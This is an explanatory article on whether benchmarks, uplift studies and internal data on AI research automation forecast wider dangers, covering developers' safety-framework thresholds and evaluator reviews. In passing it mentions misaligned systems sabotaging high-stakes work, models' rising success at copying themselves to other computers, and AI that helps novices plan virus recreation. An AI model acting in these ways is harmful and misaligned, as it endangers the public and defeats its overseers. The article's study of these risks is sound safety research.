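# Do measurements of AI research capability predict wider AI risk?

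## What is measured, and what it is meant to predict

AI research automation is the use of AI systems, with or without people directing them, to help build better AI systems. This work includes thinking up ideas, writing code for experiments, watching long training runs for signs of failure, and interpreting the results. Research measurements are the ways AI developers and outside evaluators try to measure how good AI systems are at this work. They include test scores, studies of how much faster people work with AI, and companies' own records.

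Developers want these measurements for commercial reasons and for safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a document that names capability levels, or thresholds, and the stronger safeguards the company plans for a model that reaches one. Most thresholds concern dangerous capabilities, such as mounting cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons, which could contribute to severe harm. All three frameworks also have thresholds for AI research. Skill at training other models does not harm anyone by itself, so much of the case for the research thresholds depends on what developers expect to follow. Evidence can show whether it does follow, and whether research measurements give warning early enough to be useful.

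### Three kinds of measurement

Most of the existing data are scores on tasks. A typical example is MLE-bench, which OpenAI researchers released in 2024. They took 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model, and gave each one to an AI agent. The agent receives the data and the rules, trains a model and submits predictions, and the researchers check whether the entry would have won a medal against the original competitors. Such tests are cheap to repeat on every new model. Some evaluators convert the scores into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and largely omit other parts of research,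 such as coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue.

Uplift studies measure how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. METR randomly decided whether the programmers could use AI tools on each of 246 tasks in their own projects. With the tools of early 2025, they took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. Trials like this take much more effort than running a benchmark, and an easier substitute is to ask staff how much faster they think AI makes them.

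The third source is internal company data on how researchers spend their time, how computing power is allocated, and how quickly each new model improves on the last. This data comes closest to real research, but outsiders can rarely see or check it. An exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent about eleven weeks with the company's data and interviewed employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

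### The thresholds in the safety frameworks

The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers automated research in any field where fast progress could upset international security, including energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. Anthropic tests only AI research for now, because that field probably suits the present strengths of AI systems and is "more tractable to assess than capabilities in other domains". The company also watches AI research because it alone could speed up AI progress until all the other threats in the policy "develop very quickly". Those threats are chemical and biological weapons and the sabotage of high-stakes work by misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Anthropic's table has no separate row for cyberattack.

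The three companies word their thresholds differently, but each has one test of what AI systems can do and another of how fast progress is.

| Developer and version | Test of ability | Test of pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | The company observes or expects AI capabilities in aggregate to advance at double the baseline rate, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling |
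| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | High: help equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline. Critical: an agent that outdoes human research scientists | Critical: a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | A model could fully automate the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |

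Anthropic's test of pace now requires progress to be double both the rate that Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Many discussions still quote the test as it appeared in version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, which described two years of 2018–2024 progress compressed into one. That phrase could mean that researchers became twice as productive or that AI capabilities grew twice as fast, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the second.

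Doubling a growth rate is a demanding condition because yearly gains multiply. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times the computing power and get three times as much out of each unit, a ninefold gain. At double that rate, one year would have to bring the gains of two such years, or roughly an 81-fold gain.

On 10 November 2026, in a filing ahead of its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic reached this conclusion from the general pace of its progress and its expectations for later models, not from the behaviour of the models it already had. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because an expectation is enough under the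 policy. Anthropic therefore based its announcement on forecasts that outsiders have not seen in full.

Crossing such a threshold is a signal and need not be dangerous in itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed what it called the company's "early warning threshold", but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

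OpenAI similarly describes its framework as a guide for spotting progress in capability and planning how to respond. It does not deploy a model rated High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. For a model rated Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises OpenAI for giving no criterion for telling a "superhuman research-scientist" from a model that already beats people at narrow tasks. It also notes that outside bodies tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. Forecasters cannot check whether crossing a threshold predicted anything if they cannot tell when a model crossed it.

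### Predictive validity

Predictive validity is how well a measurement taken now forecasts a separate outcome observed later. The idea comes from psychological testing. To find the predictive validity of a hiring test, an employer keeps the scores of the people she hires, waits a year, and compares the scores with how well each person does the job. Her judgement of their work has to be independent of the scores.

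Whether a test measures what its name says is often confused with whether it predicts anything else. An arithmetic exam made up of long word problems may really test reading, and a Kaggle contest may reward skill at contests more than the ability to do research. This is a fair complaint about a test, but it does not settle whether the test is a good predictor. The arithmetic exam could predict job performance rather well if the job involves a lot of reading.

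Two scores can agree when measured at the same time without either one predicting later results. Suppose applicants who do well on an employer's hiring test also do well on a rival test that afternoon. The employer has learnt that the tests overlap, but not how the applicants will perform next year. Similarly, models that are good at machine-learning tasks may also be good at finding flaws in software when evaluators test both on the same day. That is useful to know, but it gives no advance notice of the ability to find flaws.

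Philosophers have lately brought this way of thinking to machine learning. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that a benchmark score on its own supports only a modest conclusion, about how a model will do on further examples of the same sort. Even that needs conditions: the test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Anything more ambitious needs further assumptions, which the researcher should state and then look for evidence on. They write the scheme as

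M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measurement of a set of models F, A is the set of assumptions, and I is the conclusion. With an AI research score as M(F) and "dangerous capabilities will arrive sooner" as I, nearly all the weight falls on A.

Scores on AI tests have mostly risen over time, so almost any of them will seem to predict almost any other, even if the two are unrelated. A research score should therefore be compared with a forecast that extends the dangerous capability's own past trend. The score is useful as a warning if adding it makes that forecast more accurate.

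### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

A measure may track danger closely but still signal it too late. Economists classify their statistics by timing. Building permits for new homes are a leading indicator because builders need them before construction starts, and they tend to fall before the economy does. Industrial production is a coincident indicator, which moves more or less in step with the economy. The average time that unemployed people have been out of work is a lagging indicator, which can keep rising for months after a recovery starts. Coincident and lagging indicators help confirm what has happened, but someone who has to decide now needs a leading indicator that gives enough warning. A research measurement's lead time is the interval between its signal and the arrival of the danger it is meant to predict.

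Whether a measure leads or lags depends on the outcome it is compared with, so calling a measure "leading" is confusing unless the outcome is named. Chan and colleagues classify capability tests as leading indicators of whether AI could automate AI research. Anthropic, in the filing that Zinner quotes, warned that much of its evidence on acceleration "is derived from lagging indicators". Both are right, because they refer to different outcomes. A model can pass research tasks before a company has reorganised its work around it, so the score leads automation. A rising trend across several models appears only after people have done the research that produced them, so it lags research speed. That same trend might still lead the ability to help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes both kinds of indicator, with the superhuman research agent labelled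 as leading and the fivefold speed-up as lagging.

### Two routes from research scores to danger elsewhere

An AI system's score on training models might have a bearing on cyberattack or biology for two reasons, and each calls for different evidence.

AI systems that are good at research speed it up, and faster research brings every capability sooner, including dangerous ones. This is how Anthropic's policy connects research capability to wider risk. Chan and colleagues also warn that automation could hasten destructive capabilities, including those related to weapons of mass destruction. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that the speed of progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

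A signal by this route concerns when a dangerous capability will arrive. Suppose the capability is 24 months away at the ordinary pace of progress, and the pace then doubles. It is now 12 months away. The research measurement reveals the doubling, but the 24-month estimate has to come from somewhere else, and the speed-up that triggers the alarm also halves the time left to respond. The route also depends on which models a company uses in its own laboratory. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration are internal and unreleased, so tests on public models could miss the cause.

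Faster research could also bring defences sooner, which is the main complication in inferring greater danger from faster progress. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI forecasting that helps governments anticipate biological or nuclear attacks. If forecasting is easier to automate than weapons knowledge, automation could leave the world better defended at any given level of threat. But they suggest that safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure.

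On the common-cause route, a research score can predict risk even if AI does not speed up AI research. More computing power and better training make a model better at many things at once, including AI research and dangerous tasks. The score then works like a barometer, which usually falls before a storm but does not cause it. However strong the correlation, the score gives warning only if, as models improve, they become good at research before they become dangerous.

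Anthropic has remarked that AI research suits the present strengths of AI systems, which is some reason to expect the signal to appear there first. But performance in a field where models are unusually strong is a poor guide to performance in other fields. A developer that trains its model heavily on code will raise the model's research scores without necessarily improving its knowledge of biology. The common cause probably links research scores more closely to cyberattack risk than to biological weapons risk, because cyberattack shares many skills with machine-learning engineering.

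The two routes can operate together, but they produce different evidence. If the common cause is at work, models from different companies that do well on research tasks should also do well on dangerous ones, whether or not anybody uses them for research. If the causal route is at work, research within a company should speed up over time, and its later models should improve faster than the old trend. If a company stopped using AI in its research, its models' research scores would no longer predict faster progress through the causal route, but they would still predict dangerous capabilities through the common cause.

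### The links in the causal route

The causal route runs from the research score to the speed of research, then to growth in general capability, and then to growth in a particular dangerous capability. The score's predictive value can weaken at each step.

A better benchmark score may not mean faster research. Chan and colleagues call it unclear how directly benchmark gains turn into productivity, given the friction of fitting AI tools into real work. The speed-up is also limited by how much of the work the benchmark covers. If a benchmark measures coding, coding takes a third of a project's time, and AI makes it three times as fast, the whole project takes seven ninths as long, a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Even if the coding took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 1.5 times. Uplift studies are the natural evidence on whether better scores mean faster research, because they measure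 how long people take.

Faster researchers, in turn, need not mean proportionately faster progress. Experiments need computing power, so a team with twice as many ideas but the same number of chips has to wait to test them. In a footnote to its threshold, Anthropic distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity because "doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress". METR's figures from Anthropic suggest that the gap may be wide. The Indian Express reports that employees with access to the strongest internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, while benchmark growth ran at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The two numbers cover different periods, and the first comes from informal polls, so their ratio should not be taken as a measurement. Still, 12 would have been a very poor forecast of the pace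 of progress. Only internal data can do much to establish how productivity affects progress, and they have to separate the contribution of AI from that of extra staff and computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

The last step is to predict a specific danger from general capability. METR's estimate for Anthropic concerns "well specified tasks", as NDTV quotes it, but many tasks in a weapons project are not well specified. Anthropic's own threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers designing, verifying, formulating and spreading an agent, and a model might improve quickly at design and slowly at the rest. A developer could also keep sensitive biology out of the training data, which would hold this capability back while general scores rose. Evidence for this step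 has to come from tests in the dangerous field itself, run on successive models over the same period as the research measurements. Cyberattack and biology need separate tests because they may not follow general capability equally closely.

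## Three views of what these measurements can warn about

Testing every dangerous field separately is slow and expensive, so a developer that expects one field to advance first has a reason to watch that field and leave the rest until later. Anthropic did this in its February 2026 *Risk Report*. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from able to automate research in "key domains" ranging from robotics and energy to cyberwarfare and AI itself. Its evidence came only from software engineering and AI research. Anthropic described AI research as "the domain we understand best" and used it as an "early proxy" for the others.

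People disagree about whether measurements of AI research capability can warn of wider AI risk. Supporters of using them this way expect AI systems to take over AI research before they take over research in other fields. Others think a common cause explains the link between research capability and wider risk, in which case a research score adds little to a general measure of capability. A third group distrusts all indirect tests and wants evaluators to measure each danger directly.

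### AI research as an early warning

The case for watching AI research rests on the causal route, by which faster research brings every danger sooner. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit, thinks fewer than a hundred people may be behind the biggest advances in the field today. A company whose AI systems matched those people could run thousands or millions of copies. Estimates from interviews with AI researchers put the speed-up at between two and twenty times, and Davidson considers a thousandfold gain in capability within a year possible. These estimates vary too widely to plan around, but even the lowest would double the pace of research. On this view, an early but rough warning from AI research is more useful than a precise one from biology that comes too late.

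The signal is early only if AI systems become good at AI research before they become good at research elsewhere. Anthropic's February report gave no reason to expect this beyond the company's familiarity with the field, but there are good reasons. AI companies train their models heavily on the skills involved, both to sell coding tools and to speed up their own work. Code also suits reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts, because a computer can run a program and grade it within seconds. A biologist testing a laboratory protocol may have to wait days for cells to grow.

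AI companies also use their models every day. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 to its own staff before releasing it to anyone else, and they used it heavily for coding and generating data. A new ability in AI research would therefore show up first among people who know how to recognise it. A robotics company would start later, with a model that nobody had adapted to its machines. Results in AI research are also easy to check, because an experiment meant to cut a model's error rate ends by measuring that rate. In drug development, even a very capable model has to wait for somebody to run the trial.

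This argument is much stronger for biology than for cyberattack. Like AI research, a hacking exercise takes place on a computer and has a clear result (the attacker gets into the other machine or does not), so it is hard to see why AI systems would become good at AI research much earlier than at hacking.

If AI systems always master AI research before weapons research, then a model that fails at AI research will also fail at weapons research, and its developer has no immediate reason to worry about weapons research. This is how Anthropic used the proxy in February. Once models succeed at AI research, though, a developer can't tell from the order alone whether weapons research will follow in a month or in five years. To know when to act, it also needs to know the lead time.

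The proxy also doesn't cover the danger that a model could help a novice make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic assessed that danger directly and applied the proxy to automated research, meaning work that advances a technical field. Because of the weapons danger, Anthropic already kept Opus 4.6 under the stricter of its two sets of safeguards, even though it thought the model was far from automating research.

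### METR's reply, and what Anthropic did next

METR (2026) replied to Anthropic's argument in May 2026. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

METR discussed the proxy in its full *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It thought the claim "likely to be correct" but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing early signs of automation across several sciences. It said Anthropic could compare AI systems with human experts in each field, run randomised uplift trials, or collect the impressions of experts who had tried to automate their own work. Where models were still very weak, it thought simple benchmark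 results might be enough.

METR did not investigate the claim deeply because it lacked expertise in weapons and cybersecurity. Its "likely" is therefore an informed impression from an organisation that knows AI research far better than those two fields. METR also said it was uncertain whether Anthropic's finding about capabilities was enough to call the risk from automated research low.

METR's doubts were partly about AI research itself. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, research would not be fully automated, but progress could still speed up enormously. METR also criticised the staff survey on which Anthropic had relied most heavily.

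Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, went some way towards the comparison that METR wanted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes checks on robotics, biotechnology, energy, semiconductors, weapons development, neurotechnology and nanotechnology. One person whom Anthropic interviewed estimated that AI had sped up robotics research by 10%. In biotechnology, AI had not yet done much to shorten the development cycle, because of physical bottlenecks and because laboratories had not rethought how they work. The median estimate among the Anthropic staff surveyed in February was a productivity gain of 100%. These are all guesses, and the robotics figure is a single person's, but the gap is wide and in the direction that Anthropic expected.

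Interviews like these suggest that AI research is ahead today, but Mowshowitz's account of the report includes no argument from Anthropic that it will stay ahead. He himself predicts that other fields will lag, except perhaps narrow ones such as mathematics. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), likewise describes Anthropic's treatment of automated research as "less formalized" than its treatment of misalignment. Mowshowitz also finds it odd that Anthropic still leaves cyberattack out of its core threat models. Cyberattack is the field most likely to keep pace with AI research, so the argument METR asked for in support of the proxy matters most there.

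### A common cause

People who favour the common-cause explanation can accept that research scores and dangers rise together, but they deny that research scores deserve special attention. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that the length of cyber task that AI systems could complete had doubled every eight months. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* called this similar to METR's results for software tasks, although AISI has since revised its figure. Similar growth rates are consistent with a common cause, but they are weak evidence for one because most AI scores are rising.

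The claim is easier to test when written out. Let a model's score on research tasks be

R = aG + r

and its score on a dangerous task be

D = bG + d

where G is the model's general capability, a and b are positive constants, and r and d are the parts of each score that general capability does not explain. Evaluators can estimate G with a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. If r and d are unrelated, someone who already knows G gains nothing from R when predicting D. In practice the index only approximates G, but it is steadier than any single test. If each of 20 tests has a typical random error of 10 points, and the errors are independent, their average has an error of about 2.2 points (10 divided by the square root of 20).

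A research score could still be useful. The leftover parts r and d may overlap, as they probably do for cyberattack, which shares skills with AI research. R may also rise before D does. Or AI systems may speed up research, so that a high R today makes G grow faster next year, which is the causal route again. The common-cause view assumes that these effects are small.

One of Anthropic's models is evidence against that bet. Mowshowitz reports that an internal model called Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's capability index, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for the earlier Mythos 5, on CoBench, an Anthropic test in which models try to find the root causes of problems that the company's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Anyone watching only the general index would have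 missed most of the change. This is one model and one test, and Mowshowitz suspects the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic did not try to give it a full range of general skills.

If he is right, the example is also a problem for the early-warning view, because a jump that came from specialised training has no bearing on biology.

### Measuring each danger directly

Sceptics of indirect tests question how a developer should use a research score. Nobody can tell from a model's medal in a Kaggle contest how much it could help with a pathogen, so any biology threshold based on a research score is close to arbitrary. A low threshold would cause false alarms until staff learnt to ignore it, and a high one might never be triggered.

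*Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, argues that "performance on one benchmark doesn't say much about performance on another". Its example is that someone who watched speech recognition scores in 2013 might have guessed their level in 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. This is weaker evidence about current AI, because researchers in 2013 built separate systems for separate tasks, whereas one model can now take all the tests.

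A better argument is that direct tests find things no research benchmark could. In the work Transformer describes, AISI found that non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as non-experts with only the internet. It tested this in a real laboratory. It also found that models' success rates on its tests of self-replication (copying themselves to other computers) had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Events can also be informative. In August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing a series of recent cybersecurity incidents.

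Some people who want earlier warning propose testing for precursors, the smaller abilities a model needs before it can do something dangerous. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, argued for a graded scale of precursors, which would give developers clearer warnings and finer tripwires. But it defined a precursor strictly, as a "but for" skill, one without which the dangerous act would be impossible. Skill at training models is not a precursor in biology by this definition, because a model could coach a novice through a laboratory procedure without being able to train anything. Apollo has since run an experiment on precursor tests and recommends measuring the dangerous capability directly.

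A direct test of a dangerous capability gives no advance warning if a model passes it only once the model is dangerous. Evaluators can get around this by setting easier versions of the same task and extending the trend, much as AISI's cyber results allow, but such a forecast assumes that progress will continue at its past pace. Automated research could change that pace, and a developer that measured only dangerous capabilities would discover the acceleration after it had begun. Direct tests also need specialists, and even METR, an experienced evaluator, did not have them for weapons or cybersecurity.

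### Where the views part

The first step of the early-warning argument is that research scores track real AI research, so the argument fails if they do not. The common-cause argument would still hold, because it requires only that the scores be a rough gauge of general ability.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, brought experts together in July 2025 to discuss whether faster research speeds up AI progress in general. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes some observers who expect fully automated research and rapid acceleration, and others who see a "mundane extension of existing software tools". If the second group is right, there may be little acceleration to warn about, and past trends in each dangerous field are a decent guide to the future.

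Some other dangers may not rise with general progress. Anthropic's February report concentrates on chemical and biological weapons partly because knowledge can speed up their development much more than that of nuclear weapons, which is limited mainly by access to materials. The case for testing dangers directly grows with each one that a research score doesn't track.

Whether research scores rise before other dangers appear matters most to people who use those scores as a proxy for wider risk. If the scores don't rise first, a low score does not rule out danger elsewhere, even if the two are usually closely correlated.

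Even a real early warning could come too late to be useful. A company that takes four months to test a model, argue about the result and act on it gains nothing from three months' warning. Noise in the measurements can hide a change of pace until results from several more models confirm it. Under-elicitation, which is testing that fails to draw out everything a model can do, makes every kind of score too low, including scores on direct tests of danger.

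## Do scores on research tasks track real AI research?

The early-warning argument depends on research scores reflecting how well models do real AI research. Most of these scores come from tasks designed to be easy to grade, so the most important evidence is how the same models perform on work that wasn't designed as a test.

### Contests, replications and eight-hour projects

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 75 Kaggle contests, chosen from 5,673 finished ones because they resembled modern machine-learning engineering and could still be graded. An agent gets 24 hours and one graphics processor for each contest. Its score is the percentage of attempts that earn at least a bronze medal, which in a contest with a thousand or more teams means a place in the top tenth. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest score at launch, 16.9%. Results depended heavily on the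 scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and keeps it working. GPT-4o scored 8.7% with a scaffold written for Kaggle and 0.8% with a general-purpose one.

These scores are now out of date. *The FM Agent* (2025) reported that a new agent system beat every system its makers compared it with, on every measure in the benchmark, and almost always submitted a valid entry. In 2024, GPT-4o submitted a valid entry only 55% of the time, even with the better scaffold. But a Kaggle agent still starts work after somebody else has collected the data, chosen the question and decided how to grade the answer.

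*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a researcher's job. It gives agents 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, the agent has to write code from scratch that reproduces the results, without looking at the original code. One of each paper's authors helped write its marking scheme, which splits the work into small pass-or-fail items. Across the 20 papers there are 8,316 items, weighted by importance. If a paper has two main results, weighted 3 and 1, and the agent passes a fifth of the items for the first and all of those for the second, it scores (3 × 0.2 + 1 × 1) / 4, or 40%. An AI judge marks the attempts because a human expert would need tens of hours for each one.

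PaperBench tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers. When it launched in April 2025, the best agent scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with machine-learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. In a cheaper version of the benchmark, the judge reads the agent's code without anyone running it. For o1, the correlation between scores on the two versions was only 0.48, so its scores on the cheaper version accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in its full scores. Even within one benchmark, writing plausible code was only a weak predictor of replicating the paper.

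METR's RE-Bench has seven problems in machine-learning research engineering. Human experts worked on the same problems for about eight hours each, so agents can be compared directly with people. The benchmark is small, but METR also uses its problems in its better-known measure, the time horizon.

### How the time horizon works

A medal rate and a replication score can't be compared. The time horizon puts very different kinds of tasks on one scale, based on how long each would take a person.

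Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, ranging from picking out a type of file, which takes seconds, to projects of up to 30 hours. Skilled people in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempted most of the tasks, and their successful times set each task's length. (For 21 tasks the researchers estimated it.) Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. For every model, the researchers fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

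p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure finds h and β. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ gives 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

If a model has an h of 2 hours and a β of 1, the formula with natural logarithms simplifies to p = h/(h + t). The model's chance of success is 2/2.5, or 80%, on a 30-minute task and 2/10, or 20%, on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be 2 hours, but the 80% horizon would shrink to seven and a half minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.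 The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, explains that when METR revised the suite in January 2026, it found that the horizon had doubled every three to four months among models released since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's update of 20 November still puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year.

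Time horizons are based on how long tasks take skilled people who are new to the project, so a model with a one-week horizon can't necessarily do everything an employee does in a week. When Kwa and colleagues timed work on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times predicted. At that ratio, a contractor's 40-hour task would take a maintainer about two to eight hours. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes the stronger complaint that METR took its human times from a very small and biased sample of its peers. This would matter a great deal for the claim that a model has reached a one-week horizon, but less for the doubling time, which stays the same if every human time is too long by the same factor.

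### Running out of hard tasks

Many of these tests are now saturated. Under the formula, a model with a 40-hour horizon and a β of 1 should pass about 83% of eight-hour tasks, and a model with an 80-hour horizon about 91%. On RE-Bench's seven tasks, that is 5.8 passes versus 6.4, a difference far too small to detect, although the second model can handle tasks twice as long.

METR met this problem in early 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few tasks hard enough to set an upper limit on its ability. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. Longer tasks would help, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people timed on each one, would take 3,200 hours of specialist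 work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR has nevertheless built some much longer tasks and added them in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), though, as the title indicates, the problem remains.

Anthropic has moved away from its own automated research tests for the same reason. Once its models had saturated them, it put more weight on the staff survey that METR criticised, and it has since built CoBench from problems its employees had already solved. The old tests were useful while models failed them, because a model that cannot do short engineering tasks is clearly not about to replace a research team. A pass is much less informative, because the model could be slightly or far beyond the level tested.

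### Speeding up training code

Before they saturate, scores can also rise very quickly without research speeding up to match. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The speed-up achieved by Anthropic's best model rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

The size of a speed-up depends on how much waste the starting code contains, so this result does not show a 17-fold improvement in research ability. METR has tried a similar task, the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already removed most of the waste. In this public project, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR started six AI models from an advanced point in that sequence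 and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Opus 4.8 is newer than the model that scored 52, so the difference must come mostly from the task. Models have become very good at finding known improvements in unoptimised code, but they add much less where those improvements are already in place, as they are in most new AI research. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that a 1% gain in the speedrun takes a person about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, so the best agents were doing work of some value. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the record, but that many were not very original.

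### Papers that their authors rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions whose answers were not yet public. They used two papers that separate teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a model has changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model usage and money for graphics processors. A member of the original team then scored the agent's paper on the conference's scale of 1 to 6.

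Before the test, nine of eleven specialist collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Instead, the agents did all of the engineering. They searched the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. But the authors gave the papers scores of 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. They began with sensible ideas, close to the ones the authors had tried first, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on its approach after five. Both had more than half of their model budget left at the end. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the work was not good enough, but they added caveats to their claims and continued in the same direction.

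Two papers are too few to settle how good AI agents are at research. The markers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answer to the question. However, the faults they found were basic, such as drawing a general conclusion from a handful of failed tests. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold, went wrong in nearly all the same ways. The AI reviews also contained many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. If AI systems can judge research reliably, developers could use those judgements as a training signal, and the agents' weakness at research might not last. But the AI reviewers saw only bad papers, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised a good one.

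Models have improved since, but METR found a similar weakness in newer models in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its own researchers scored them and considered none of them useful. The same models continued to improve exponentially on tasks that a computer can check.

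### What the suites leave out

All of these results point to the same parts of research missing from the task suites. The tasks have clear goals, whereas a researcher often starts with a vague one, such as finding out why a model behaves oddly, and has to work out what would count as an answer. Researchers also have to choose the question, which a benchmark designer has already done for the agent. Feedback is slower in real research too. An agent in a Kaggle contest can measure its progress on held-out data within minutes, but it may take months to learn whether a decision about how to train a large model was right.

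METR scored its tasks for "messiness" on a scale of 16, counting features such as a novel problem or scarce resources. Second Thoughts gives the average as 3.2, with no task above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but Kwa and colleagues found that performance improved at about the same pace on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. This is some evidence that the trend carries over to real work. But the messier half is still tidy by the standards of a research project, so we can infer little from this result about the range where most research lies.

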